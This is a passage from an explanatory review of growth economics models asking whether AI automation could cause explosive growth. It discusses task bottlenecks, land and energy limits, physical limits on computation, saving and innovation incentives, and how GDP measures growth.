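Only one of the nine combinations produces a Type I explosion. Its machines can reproduce but not improve themselves, so improvements have to come from people, whose number doesn't depend on output. Other Type I explosions in these models generally also have a source outside the feedback loop, such as a growing population or an assumed rate of technical progress. This source can raise the growth rate year after year, but it doesn't speed up as the economy grows.

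In a Type II explosion, accumulable factors reproduce themselves with increasing returns. Suppose machines do all research and 80% of goods tasks in the Cobb-Douglas model, with φ at −2 and σ at 1. In the long run, capital increases about tenfold each time technology doubles, and both growth rates rise by 26%. Each doubling of technology therefore takes 79% as long as the one before, so even without any outside source of growth, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

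*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds the feedback loops into one number, the total elasticity. This is the percentage by which the pace of discovery rises when technology rises by 1%, counting every route by which technology affects research. Technology's growth rate rises if the total elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. In the top row of the main table, existing technology affects research directly with strength φ, and the route through output and capital adds β, so the condition there uses the sum φ + β.

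Type I growth often occurs only at a single point between steady growth and a Type II explosion. In a model that Trammell and Korinek adapt from Hanson's work, nobody does research, and technology improves as a by-product of making goods. If the amount of improvement per year is proportional to output and the workforce grows by 1% a year, output grows in the long run by 2% a year when machines do a third of the tasks, by 5.5% when they do 45%, and by 25.5% when they do 49%. At exactly half, growth is Type I: the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at any given time. Above half, the explosion is Type II and happens even if the workforce doesn't grow.

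Type I would be less of a coincidence if technology had a maximum growth rate, for instance because experiments have to be done in sequence. Even a fully automated economy would then have only a Type I explosion. In the 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek suggest that better technology might raise the maximum itself, but say that the effect on growth is speculative. The integral test shows that a Type II explosion is possible if the maximum rises as any positive power of A, but that growth is at most Type I if the maximum rises only with the logarithm of A.

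### How a few human tasks limit output

Partial automation can cause a Type II explosion in the Cobb-Douglas model, but not if tasks are complements and people keep doing a fixed share of them. Jones and Tonetti show why with an extreme example in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes.

Suppose there are 100 equally important tasks and ε is ½. Output is then the harmonic mean of the amounts done of each task, which is 1 divided by the average of their reciprocals. If the economy does one unit of every task, output is 1. If machines then do an infinite amount of 95 tasks, the reciprocals for those tasks fall to zero. The average reciprocal falls from 1 to 0.05, so output rises to 1/0.05, or 20.

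In general, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−c))^(ε/(1−ε))

where c is the share of total costs that went to the automated tasks beforehand. The table applies this formula to different shares. Jones and Tonetti put software at about 2% of the US economy, and they take cognitive work to be half of all labor income, or a third of the economy.

| Tasks with infinite productivity | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 | ε = 1 |
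|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | infinite |
| Cognitive work (33%) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 | infinite |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 | infinite |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1 million | infinite |

The last column shows that the Cobb-Douglas case is unusual, because infinite productivity at a single task makes output infinite if ε is exactly 1. Gains also vary widely among complements. An ε of 0.75 allows gains hundreds of times larger than an ε of 0.5 when machines take over 95% of the tasks.

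These gains don't account for displaced workers moving to the tasks that remain. If people did all 100 tasks at first and then moved to the last five, each of those would get 20 times as much labor. With ε at ½, output would rise 400-fold instead of 20-fold. This gain happens only once, and afterwards output grows only as fast as people get better at the five tasks.

An essential task that only people can do, and that they can't keep getting better at, blocks both types of explosion. Aghion and colleagues also consider essential tasks that machines can do but that even a superintelligent AI can't make much more productive. If machines do all of these tasks, the economy can still grow at a constant rate, like an AK economy with fixed technology. Even a Type I explosion needs continuing progress on the tasks that are hardest to improve.

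Computers are the usual precedent. Aghion and colleagues calculate that the fastest machines became about 10^11 times as fast between 1943 and 2016, while economic growth did not accelerate. Jones and Tonetti add that computers' share of income in US private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent data, even though computing power became far more plentiful. This happens when an abundant input complements scarce ones. This record is good evidence about computers that needed people to direct them, but weaker evidence about AI systems that can also take over those people's tasks.

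Complements can also produce a temporary acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that elasticities can change as the economy grows, so feedback that is strong enough to accelerate growth now may later weaken. Suppose research combines equal amounts of capital and human labor, with ε at ½ and φ at 0.7. A 1% increase in capital at first raises research output by 0.5%, so the total elasticity is 1.2, and growth accelerates if capital and technology grow at the same rate. Once capital has increased 2.3-fold, another 1% of capital adds only 0.3% to research output, which lowers the total elasticity to 1 and ends the acceleration.

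### What would restart an explosion

The obvious reply is that the last 5% of tasks will eventually be automated too. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will probably still do some work for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. These tasks are hard for machines, which is a reason to expect automation to take longer but not to think it will never happen. An economy 20 or 400 times richer could also spend much more on inventing machines to do them.

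New tasks could replace the old ones, as they have in the past. Trammell and Korinek accept that someone who tracks automation on a fixed list of tasks may therefore underestimate how far away full automation is. But people have a limited set of physical and mental abilities. Once machines have all of them, they can also do any new task that a person could do. (Work that customers want a human to do, such as professional sport, is a separate matter, because better machines don't remove the demand for it.)

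If machines take over every remaining task by some date, the economy moves to the bottom row of the main table. The explosion is Type I if research still depends on people, and Type II if capital can also substitute for people in research or if research is Cobb-Douglas.

Full automation isn't necessary, because complementary tasks hold back output only when capital is plentiful relative to labor. Suppose machines can do 95 of 100 equally important tasks, and one machine does the work of one person. Until there are 19 machines per worker, there are too few machines to do all 95 tasks on the same scale as the other five. Some workers therefore do tasks that machines could do, and each additional machine replaces one of them. Capital and labor are perfect substitutes at this margin, even though the tasks are complements. If machines can do 99 of the tasks, this lasts until there are 99 machines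 per worker. So if the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking faster than the number of machines per worker rises, those tasks never limit output. Trammell and Korinek credit this result to Korinek and Suh.

The data model by Farboodi and colleagues shows how automation could keep winning this race. The share of tasks that people do is

L/(K·D^η)

where D is the stock of data and η is a positive number measuring how much data helps automation. The share falls faster than capital per worker rises, because data accumulates too. New data arrives at a rate equal to the labor available per human task, which works out as K·D^η. If the saving rate doesn't dwindle to zero, capital eventually grows in proportion to data, so

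dD/dt ∝ D^(1+η)

Output becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive η, and full automation arrives on the same date. The assumption that η stays constant until then is weak, because records of ordinary production might make it easy to automate warehouses but help much less with the last few tasks.

Davidson and colleagues similarly conclude that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion in their model if automation advances fast enough.

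Jones and Tonetti study a closer race, in which the human share of tasks approaches zero but never reaches it, and capital's share of income settles at a constant, s_K. Research uses part of the economy's output, and new ideas improve both machines and workers. Growth then explodes, even with a fixed population, if

[λ/(1−φ)]·[θ_L + θ_K·s_K/(1−s_K)] > 1

Here λ is the exponent on research spending, and θ_L and θ_K are the percentages by which workers and machines get better at their tasks when the stock of ideas rises by 1%. The condition resembles γ > 1, but capital's share of income replaces the share of automated tasks. If capital earns a third of income, λ is 1, φ is −2 and ideas don't help workers, a 1% increase in ideas has to make machines more than 6% better at their tasks (θ_K > 6). A tiny human share of tasks isn't enough to meet the condition.

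Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues from the same reasoning that the large gains will be delayed, because growth will accelerate only once automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. For example, computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

### Which case is the natural one

Aghion and colleagues focus on the case where research tasks are complements, which they call the natural case. One of their reasons is that if the tasks were substitutes, researchers would not be essential, and accumulating capital would be enough to produce explosive growth under fairly general conditions, even without further automation.

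Trammell and Korinek object that this reasoning screens out the very outcomes in question. They think most economists have paid little attention to explosive growth because of a habit of studying only models in which long-run growth is roughly constant, and not because every plausible model rules it out. If economists reject a model because it explodes, the models they keep can't tell them whether AI will cause an explosion. (When they quote Aghion and colleagues, Trammell and Korinek mistakenly insert "gross substitutes" as the natural case. The original means complements.)

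There is good evidence that capital and labor have been complements so far. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many estimates, by Gechert and colleagues, that puts the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.3 on average, and a study by Oberfield and Raval that puts it between 0.5 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower still. In their 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek reject Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman's argument that capital and labor are already substitutes. They argue that if this were true, growth should be accelerating and labor's share of income should be falling, but they find no rise in growth and at most a modest rise in capital's share.

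The two sides largely agree about the present but differ over how far a model of AI should rely on it. For Trammell and Korinek, the central question is whether and when AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own, which past estimates can't settle.

The lack of an explosion in the past is also weaker evidence about whether research tasks are substitutes than Aghion and colleagues' argument implies. With φ at −2 and machines doing about a third of goods tasks, substitutable research tasks would not have caused an explosion. The lack of one is stronger evidence about goods tasks, because if those are substitutes, they lead to an explosion whatever the value of φ, though a slow one if ε is barely above 1.

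## Land, energy and other physical limits

The outcomes in the previous section assumed that natural resources never run short. But machines that build machines need space, energy and metal, and saving can't create more land. Suppose machines do every task in goods production but also need land, W, which is fixed and stands for all natural resources:

Y = A·K^(1−v)·W^v

The exponent v is land's share of income. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share today at less than 5%, with no clear upward trend.

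Since land doesn't grow, output grows at g, the growth rate of technology, plus 1 − v times the growth rate of capital. With a constant saving rate, capital and output eventually grow at the same rate, which must then be

growth rate of Y = g/v

A fixed resource in Cobb-Douglas form turns the Type I explosion into growth at a constant rate, however small the resource's share. The table adds land to the earlier AK economy, with technology still improving by 2% a year. If land's share is 5%, output grows at 40% a year.

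| Year | Output growth, no land needed | Land share of 5% | Land share of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| 50 | 24% | 17% | 9% |
| 100 | 71% | 28% | 10% |
| 200 | 543% | 38% | 10% |
| Long run | no limit | 40% | 10% |

With a land share of 5%, the growth rate rises for more than two centuries before it levels off. Trammell and Korinek call the change of type a technicality when land's share is this small. But the long-run growth rate is very sensitive to land's share, and at 20% the acceleration is modest.

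Land makes more difference to wages. Trammell and Korinek find that wages stagnate in the long run even if technology improves workers and machines equally, because more and more machines share the same land.

### Hanson's calibration

Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), used an economy of this kind to calculate the jump from 4.3% to 45% growth mentioned earlier. Production is Cobb-Douglas, with exponents of 0.25 for labor, 0.5 for ordinary capital and 0.02 for computers, which leaves 0.23 to represent land. General technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5% a year, and the price of computers halves every two years, a fall of 34.7% a year with continuous compounding.

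While computers are too expensive to replace workers, growth is

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.52) = 4.3%

Once they are cheap enough to do any job, their exponent rises from 0.02 to 0.27 and population growth no longer matters:

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.77) = 45%

Most of the jump comes from the falling price of computers. If computers stopped getting cheaper after taking over all the work, growth would be 1% divided by 0.23, which is again 4.3%. Hanson's result therefore depends as much on falling computer prices as on automation, and it assumes that machine workers get cheaper as fast as computers do.

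Hanson considered these parameters conservative. Raising all three exponents by a fifth reduces the fixed share to about 8%, and output then doubles in less than 6 months instead of 18. Keeping some jobs exclusively human, with an exponent of 0.05, lengthens the doubling time to 27 months.

### Land when machines also do research

If machines do the research too, technology no longer grows at a fixed rate, and land is a much weaker brake. In the Cobb-Douglas model, a Type II explosion requires γ, the combined returns to accumulable factors, to be above 1. A land share of 5% puts α at 0.95. With β = 1, φ = −2 and σ = 1,

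γ = 1/(0.05 × 3) = 6.7

Land would have to earn more than a third of all income to bring γ below 1. A 5% share only delays the explosion. If capital does not depreciate and initially grows at 10% a year, output becomes infinite after 47 years, compared with 40 if land is unlimited.

The difference between the two types comes from their returns to scale. Doubling the machines in an AK economy exactly doubles output, so even a slight drag from land makes returns diminish. When machines also improve technology, doubling both machines and technology more than doubles output, and this can remain true despite some drag from land.

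With full automation and unlimited land, any contribution by machines to research is enough for a Type II explosion. Limited land brings back a minimum contribution, so with a land share of 5% and φ at −2, machines must do more than 15% of research tasks.

Hanson's paper gives an example of how little a fixed factor can matter. In one version of the model, technology improves through production experience, and 23% of production still depends on fixed factors. Lowering the exponent on human labor from 0.25 to 0.241, and raising the exponent on computers by the same amount, cuts the time output takes to double from 16 years to 13 months. Lowering it to 0.24 makes growth accelerate continually instead of holding steady.

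### Land as a complement

These results depend on the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else, ε, being exactly 1. If ε is below 1, output has a ceiling, as it does when people keep doing a fixed share of tasks, so neither type of explosion is possible. Landowners end up with nearly all income. If land starts with 5% of income and every other input becomes unlimited, output can rise 20-fold with ε at ½ and 8,000-fold with ε at ¾. An economy growing at 30% a year would reach these ceilings in about 11 and 34 years. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in which wages fall to zero as land becomes scarce.

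The ceiling holds only if there is a limit to how much people and machines can get out of the same land. Taller buildings, better crops and more efficient motors all make natural resources go further. If such technology keeps improving, output grows as fast as the technology in the long run. Whether that growth can explode then depends only on research, as it does in an economy that needs people to make its goods. With φ at −2, growth eventually slows, even if machines do all the work in both sectors.

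Growth would accelerate first, however. Trammell and Korinek point out that the slowdown begins only when the resource share has risen enough to bring γ down to 1. With φ at −2 and fully automated research, that share is one third. If the share starts at 5%, the capital stock has to grow about tenfold for it to reach one third when ε is ½, and more than 850-fold when ε is ¾.

Studies often find that the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs is well below 1 over short periods and much higher over long ones. Trammell and Korinek infer that the resource share has stayed low because people keep inventing ways to save resources. The Cobb-Douglas form therefore describes an economy that has time to adapt. An economy that doubles every two or three years has much less time to adapt during each doubling, so the lower, short-run elasticities might apply unless AI also speeds up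 the search for substitutes.

### How much room there is on Earth

According to Trammell and Korinek, the world uses energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would reach that rate in about 32 years. At 3% a year, it would take almost 290 years. The figures in *Explosive growth from AI automation* imply that sunlight delivers only about 1,100 times as much energy as the world uses, but at 30% growth, energy use would catch up just six years sooner.

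Nuclear fusion would not raise this limit much, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. To radiate twice as much heat as it now receives from the Sun, the Earth would have to be 19% hotter in absolute temperature, or about 50 °C warmer.

Leaving the planet would allow far more growth. The Sun's total output is around 20 trillion times present energy use, but energy use growing 30% a year would reach that level in a little under 120 years.

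Other resources look less restrictive than energy, or depend on it. Trammell and Korinek note that the rare-earth metals in electronics occur at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so an economy with enough energy could keep extracting them. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometers of habitable land, which leaves room for them to expand roughly 70-fold.

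### Engines, computers and the speed of light

A more efficient economy could get more out of each unit of energy, but physics limits efficiency too. Carnot's theorem says that a heat engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − Tc/Th of its heat into work, where Th and Tc are the absolute temperatures of the heat source and the surroundings. For steam at 600 °C and cooling water at 27 °C, the limit is 66%. A power station that is already 45% efficient could therefore increase its output from the same heat by less than half at these temperatures, and even turning all the heat into work would increase it only 2.2 times.

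Aghion and colleagues contrast the modest improvement in power stations with the enormous improvement in computing. Because the essential tasks that improve least hold back output, they suggest that natural laws, such as the second law of thermodynamics, may ultimately limit growth, rather than a lack of intelligence. An automated economy could still build more power stations, so Carnot's theorem, which limits how efficiently they can turn heat into work, does not rule out fast growth before energy runs short.

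Davidson argues that if such limits are common, it is surprising that none of the economy's many essential tasks has permanently stopped productivity growth. People have either improved the difficult tasks or found other ways to do the job. This is a fair point about the past, but an explosion would require far larger improvements than any the economy has made so far.

Computers also face a physical limit. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT·ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, draws about 700 watts and, by Erdil and Besiroglu's figure, performs 4 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. Each operation therefore uses around 60 million times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit.

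Because an operation erases many bits, the real room for improvement is smaller. But even a 60-million-fold gap would close in about 52 years if efficiency doubled every two years. Hanson's 45% growth relies on computers getting cheaper at that pace forever. (Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and a computer whose every step could run backward would in principle avoid it. Nobody has built a practical one.)

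The speed of light sets the most general limit. Erdil and Besiroglu mention it as an example of a constraint that no amount of investment can remove. A civilization that spreads in every direction at the speed of light occupies a volume that grows with the cube of time. If matter is spread evenly, the amount within reach grows at a rate of 3/t, where t is the number of years since the expansion began. That is 3% a year after a century and 0.3% a year after a thousand years. Any constant growth rate, however low, eventually exceeds this rate. The accelerating expansion of the universe makes the limit stricter because distant galaxies are permanently out of reach.

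### Whether value has a physical limit

These are all limits on energy, matter and computation. They limit output only if there is also a limit to the value people can get from a given amount of energy and matter.

There are good reasons to doubt such a limit. Output measures what goods are worth, and a drug that cures a disease may take no more energy to make than one that only relieves the symptoms. There is also no prospect of running out of arrangements to try. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, and a gram of matter has incomparably more. If research keeps finding arrangements that people value more, output can keep growing on a fixed supply of energy. (Part of this growth depends on how statisticians value better and newer goods.)

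The best argument that output has a physical limit starts from the physicist Jacob Bekenstein's result that a region of limited size and energy has only a finite number of distinguishable states. If the value of output depends only on the physical state of the economy, then output in such a region has a maximum value. People can have reached only a finite region by any given date, so output at that date must also be finite, which rules out a literal Type II explosion.

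The same argument does not rule out a Type I explosion, because the best possible state might improve very quickly as the region grows. To rule it out, we need the stronger premise that value per unit of matter and energy has a ceiling that holds everywhere and at all times. With that premise, output can eventually grow no faster than the cube of time, so even steady exponential growth has to end.

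Complementarity between physical and digital goods suggests a lower ceiling on growth. If people want housing, transport and food along with software and films, a fixed supply of the physical goods limits how much better off more software and films can make them. But people may stop wanting more of some physical goods. Davidson notes that people in rich countries generally have plenty of food and place little value on having more. If most physical needs are like this, an economy could meet them with a limited amount of energy and keep improving everything else.

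Nobody knows how far output could grow before reaching a physical limit. Bekenstein's result limits the number of possible physical states, but that limit is far too high to help predict growth in this century. Estimates that the economy will run out of sunlight within decades therefore also assume that energy use rises in step with output.

### Infinite output as an objection

Some critics argue that a model must be wrong if it predicts infinite output. Davidson quotes the economist Robert Solow, who wrote in 1994 that it is one thing for a quantity to pass every bound eventually and quite another to "exceed any stated bound before Christmas."

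Davidson replies that theories often work within limits and fail outside them. Newton's mechanics, for example, breaks down near the speed of light but predicts the motion of slower objects very well. The growth model should eventually fail because the loop from output to capital to better technology has to stop once the economy is using its resources in the best possible way. Further investment then achieves nothing. On this view, the model must fail before the date of divergence, but growth could still be very fast before then.

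The reply is right that a model's prediction of infinite output is not a good reason to reject everything it predicts about earlier dates. But the reply doesn't show that the model holds until physical limits take effect, and even if it does, those limits may take effect before growth becomes very fast.

Consider again the economy with a land share of 5%, φ at −2 and fully automated research, this time with energy use that rises in step with output. Output initially grows at 12% a year. After about 36 years it is 5,000 times as large, and the economy is using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Output is then growing at 54% a year. Growth has been explosive by any ordinary standard, although the economy never reaches the singularity predicted for year 47.

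If the same economy starts at 3% growth, though, it is growing at only 13% by the time it uses all the available sunlight. With φ at 0 instead of −2, it would be growing at 47% at that point. So how fast growth becomes before the economy reaches physical limits depends on the strength of the feedback and on how much automation initially raises growth.

### How soon the limits would matter

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that some resource must eventually stop output from growing, and ask whether it would do so before growth reaches 30% a year. Considering only land and energy, they estimate that world output could increase at least a hundredfold even without gains in efficiency. They conclude that growth could be explosive if the transition to full automation takes 20 years or less. However, a hundredfold increase spread evenly over 20 years is growth of 26% a year, slightly below the 30% threshold.

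Erdil and Besiroglu also make a rough estimate from history. Growth has become about 30 times faster since the agricultural era, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, slow population growth. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before growth accelerates tenfold again. One past case is weak evidence for a probability, and they themselves put the chance substantially lower after looking at particular resources. They think scarce inputs are unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

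Davidson gives less than a 50% chance that any bottleneck, physical or otherwise, would keep growth below 30%, but stresses how speculative this is. One argument is that living things grow much faster: bacteria can double every ten minutes in ideal conditions, so physics allows complex systems to grow at such rates. The comparison also illustrates the limits, since bacteria grow this fast only until they run out of food.

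*The Economics of p(doom)* lists more immediate obstacles, including energy supply, the quality of the electric grid, data center cooling and the difficulty of making chips smaller. It argues that enough investment could overcome some of these, and then assumes that energy and other hardware won't hold growth back. Its forecast of a strong acceleration relies on this assumption and so provides no evidence for it.

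The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) makes two skeptical arguments. The first is that explosive results depend on a knife-edge assumption, because an AK economy returns to ordinary, finite growth if returns to capital are even slightly below constant. This is correct about the type of growth but misleading about its speed. With a land share of 5%, returns are slightly below constant, and the economy still ends up growing at 40% a year.

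The essay also predicts that returns to research will fall toward zero without a major technological breakthrough. This is a more serious threat to a Type II explosion. But with a land share of 5% and fully automated research, the returns, 1/(1−φ), would have to drop from about 0.32 to below 0.05 to prevent one.

The second part concerns the pace of change. The essay quotes the historian Ian Morris, who points out that a century of growth at 3.5% would make the world economy about 30 times larger, and that there aren't enough of the resources we now use to support it. So even ordinary growth requires the economy to replace much of what it runs on. At 30% a year, it would have to do so in about 13 years, while building the new mines, power stations and factories. The essay expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but describes sustained growth of 30% a year as hard to imagine.

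There is less evidence about how fast an economy can build than about the total supply of energy or land. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% in its best years. They argue that 30% is not far-fetched if AI helps with the building. But China was catching up, and could buy machines and copy methods that already existed elsewhere. A world economy growing at 30% would have to invent replacements for scarce resources as well as build them.

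## Incentives, saving and the measurement of output

Even if machines can do every task and no resource runs short, someone still has to decide to pay for the research and the machines. Most of the models so far leave out both decisions. They assume that ideas arrive without anyone expecting to profit from them and that people always invest the same share of output.

### The profit from an innovation

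In an appendix to their chapter, Aghion and colleagues describe an economy where AI speeds up part of research and growth still stops. Firms do research to win a temporary monopoly, and each innovation makes the previous one obsolete, a process economists call creative destruction. Each innovation has two stages. In the machine stage, a new general-purpose technology appears, sooner with AI than without it. In the human stage, researchers invent a product that uses the technology, and the inventor earns monopoly profits until the next such product arrives.

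If each innovation multiplies productivity by q, the growth rate is

log q / (1/μ + 1/(hn))

where 1/μ is the average length of the machine stage in years, n is the share of the workforce doing research during the human stage, and h is the number of innovations a year that the whole workforce could complete if it did nothing else. Even if the machine stage takes no time at all, growth can't exceed h·log q. With a fixed workforce, the human stage therefore rules out both types of explosion.

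AI also affects n. A faster machine stage brings the next product sooner, so an inventor earns less and fewer people do research. Aghion and colleagues conclude that human research and growth fall to zero as the machine stage becomes instantaneous, but they don't derive this, and their equations don't support it. An inventor's profits end only when someone else's research produces the next product. If nobody else did research, an inventor would keep the market forever and research would pay very well, so some people continue to do it.

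The table shows the model's solution for an economy where each innovation raises productivity by 20%, the interest rate is 5%, h is 1, and a producer's profit is a ninth of its wage bill.

| Average machine stage | Workers in research during the human stage | Average human stage | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 2.9 years | 1.4% |
| 5 years | 14% | 7.0 years | 1.5% |
| 1 year | 8.3% | 12.0 years | 1.4% |
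| None | 7.4% | 13.6 years | 1.3% |

Creative destruction cancels the benefit of faster machines here, and slightly outweighs it once the machine stage is shorter than five years. But growth levels off at 1.3% rather than falling to zero.

Public funding would help, because a government can pay researchers regardless of how much their inventions earn. If the machine stage were instantaneous and a fifth of the workforce did research, growth would be 3.6% a year. That rate is still constant, and funding cannot raise it above the limit set by the human stage.

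Automating the human stage too would remove the limit, and Aghion and colleagues say growth could then explode as in their main models. Creative destruction would still shorten the life of each innovation, but that wouldn't necessarily discourage research. Firms keep entering until the expected profit from an innovation equals its cost, so cheaper research leads to more frequent innovations with shorter lives. If an innovation costs two years' profits and the interest rate is 5%, firms enter until a new one arrives about every 2.2 years. If machines cut the cost to a tenth of a year's profits, firms enter until one arrives about every five weeks. The 2026 paper *Bridging Distant Ideas* similarly studies how automation changes the cost of research when free entry determines how many research units are active.

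Imitation threatens private research more than replacement does, because a copy takes away the inventor's profits without providing the better product that a replacement brings. If AI could copy every product on the day of its release, research might be unprofitable even if nobody else innovated. Aghion and colleagues suggest that inventors may respond by keeping their methods secret instead of patenting them. But competition can also encourage research, since firms at the frontier innovate to get ahead of their rivals.

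### When people choose how much to save

Fast growth has two opposite effects on saving. A high return makes it more rewarding, but people who expect to be much richer have less reason to put money aside. Economists usually combine the two in one rule:

growth rate of consumption = (return on capital − ρ)/θ

Here ρ measures impatience and θ measures how strongly people dislike uneven consumption over time. If the return is 21%, ρ is 1% and θ is 2, people choose consumption that grows by 10% a year.

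In an AK economy with improving technology, the return on capital rises without bound, so consumption growth does too. If θ is above 1, the saving rate settles at 1/θ, which is 50% when θ is 2. Letting people choose how much to save therefore doesn't stop the Type I explosion.

Farboodi and colleagues reach a similar result for the Type II explosion in their data model. Near the explosion, the return on capital is approximately D^η, where D is the stock of data and η measures how much data helps. Consumption then grows at D^η/θ. With a saving rate of s, capital and data both grow at s·D^η, and output grows at (1+η)·s·D^η. Setting the growth of consumption equal to the growth of output gives

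s = 1/[(1+η)θ]

With η at 0.5 and θ at 2, people save a third of output, and output still becomes infinite at a finite date. (The formula can't hold if θ is below 1/(1+η), because people would have to save more than they produce.) The result assumes that tasks are symmetric and that data from one task doesn't help with another.

Both results depend heavily on θ being constant. Suppose instead that the benefit of consumption approaches a ceiling, following 1 − e^(−c), where c is consumption. The return then determines the absolute amount by which people choose to raise their consumption each year, rather than the percentage. In the AK economy with technology improving by 2% a year, output growth eventually settles at 2%. In the data model, output rises only as a power of time. Saving falls toward zero as a share of output, and neither type of explosion happens, because people value additional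 consumption too little. New kinds of goods could keep additional consumption valuable.

### Whose income pays for the machines

Automation also changes who earns the income that people save. In *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012) model people who live for two periods. The young do unskilled work and save half their wages, which they invest in machines and in their own skills. The old live off both investments and leave no bequests. In the model, machines and unskilled workers are perfect substitutes.

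In one example, machines unexpectedly become ten times as productive. The wages of the young immediately fall from 5.10 to 2.53, and since all saving comes out of those wages, the next generation has fewer machines and skills to work with. Wages eventually settle at 2.03, while the stock of machines falls by half and the stock of skills by more than two thirds. Output almost triples at first, from 18.1 to 51.9, and then drops to 22.7. People who are old when the improvement arrives gain enormously, but every later generation is worse off than those who lived before it.

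Output is still 25% higher in the end, but the loss of saving cancels most of the gain from automation. If machines kept improving forever, output would grow only a fifth as fast as their productivity, whereas an AK economy with the same improvements would have a Type I explosion. The loss of saving can therefore prevent both types of explosion, as long as the machines' owners spend everything they earn.

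That assumption is the weak point, because owners of capital can reinvest their profits. A government can also easily change the outcome. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's example, the government takes about a fifth of the machines from the old, keeps those machines running and pays the income to each new generation of young workers. The stock of machines then almost doubles in the long run, and every generation gains. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, also found that in some cases a large rise in robot productivity benefits people in the long run although a small one hurts them.

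Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation can continue without workers' savings, a point they call "automation breakaway". Suppose output is 100, continued automation requires investment of 20, and machine owners save 30% of their income while workers save 10%. If each group receives half of all income, owners save 15 and workers save 5. Once the owners' share reaches two thirds, they can finance all the investment themselves. If the saving rates were reversed, a rise in the owners' share from 50% to 80% would reduce total saving from 20 to 14, and automation would stall.

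Further automation can bring breakaway closer even if it reduces output. In the first case, if the owners' share rises from 60% to 70% while output falls by 5%, their saving increases from 18 to about 20. After breakaway, falling wages no longer threaten investment, but whether there is an explosion, and of which type, still depends on the conditions in the growth models.

### Building and testing take time

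Spending more money can't produce results instantly. No number of AI researchers can shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years, and if the next trial depends on the result, it can't start until the first one ends. Construction is also slow. The third reactor at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia took about ten years to build, and the chipmaker TSMC's first Arizona factory took more than three years to go from groundbreaking to mass production.

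If a better AI system can contribute to research only after a fixed minimum delay, a Type II explosion is impossible, but a Type I explosion is still possible. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate how fast growth can accelerate under such a delay. In the long run, the growth rate is multiplied by r, the returns to research effort, during each delay. With r at 1.39, a central estimate for AI software, the growth rate doubles every 2.1 delays, which is about six months for a three-month delay, six years for a three-year delay and 21 years for a ten-year delay. The figures for the longer delays assume that the same returns apply to research that depends on factories and power stations, which is doubtful.

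Checking results also takes time. Li and colleagues point to the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, three of which it withdrew a day later because of a sign error. An AI system can produce results much faster than other researchers can check, understand and use them. That delay would shrink if AI also did the checking.

Construction times today depend on current machines, regulations and supply chains, so they don't show how short the delays could become. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) notes that some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year if they have enough resources, and sees no reason why robots built in specialized factories couldn't multiply faster. This is evidence that very rapid reproduction is physically possible, but not that anyone could soon build power stations or chip factories that quickly. If there is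 a maximum rate of reproduction, it may limit growth only at a rate millions of times higher than today's.

Trammell thinks research that can't be done in parallel could limit how fast the economy develops. Robots might fill the world with copies of one model, and run into resource limits, before they had invented the next model. Slow adoption and internationally coordinated regulation could also hold growth back for two or three decades.

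### Explosions that GDP doesn't show

Real GDP statistics might not show a growth explosion even if there were one. Real GDP growth is the average growth of the quantities of all goods, weighted by each good's current share of spending. If a good makes up 20% of spending, a 1% increase in its quantity adds 0.2% to GDP. A good that becomes extremely abundant usually becomes cheap, and its share of spending may fall, so its growth counts for less.

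Suppose an economy produces computing and childcare, and people initially spend half their money on each. The amount of childcare stays constant. Computing grows like the Type II economy in the first table, initially at 2% a year, and its quantity becomes infinite in year 50. People value additional computing less and less, so each time its quantity doubles, its price relative to childcare falls by three quarters and spending on it relative to childcare halves.

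| Year | Quantity of computing | Growth of computing | Computing's share of spending | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| 25 | 2 | 4% | 33% | 1.3% |
| 37.5 | 4 | 8% | 20% | 1.6% |
| 49 | 50 | 100% | 2% | 2% |

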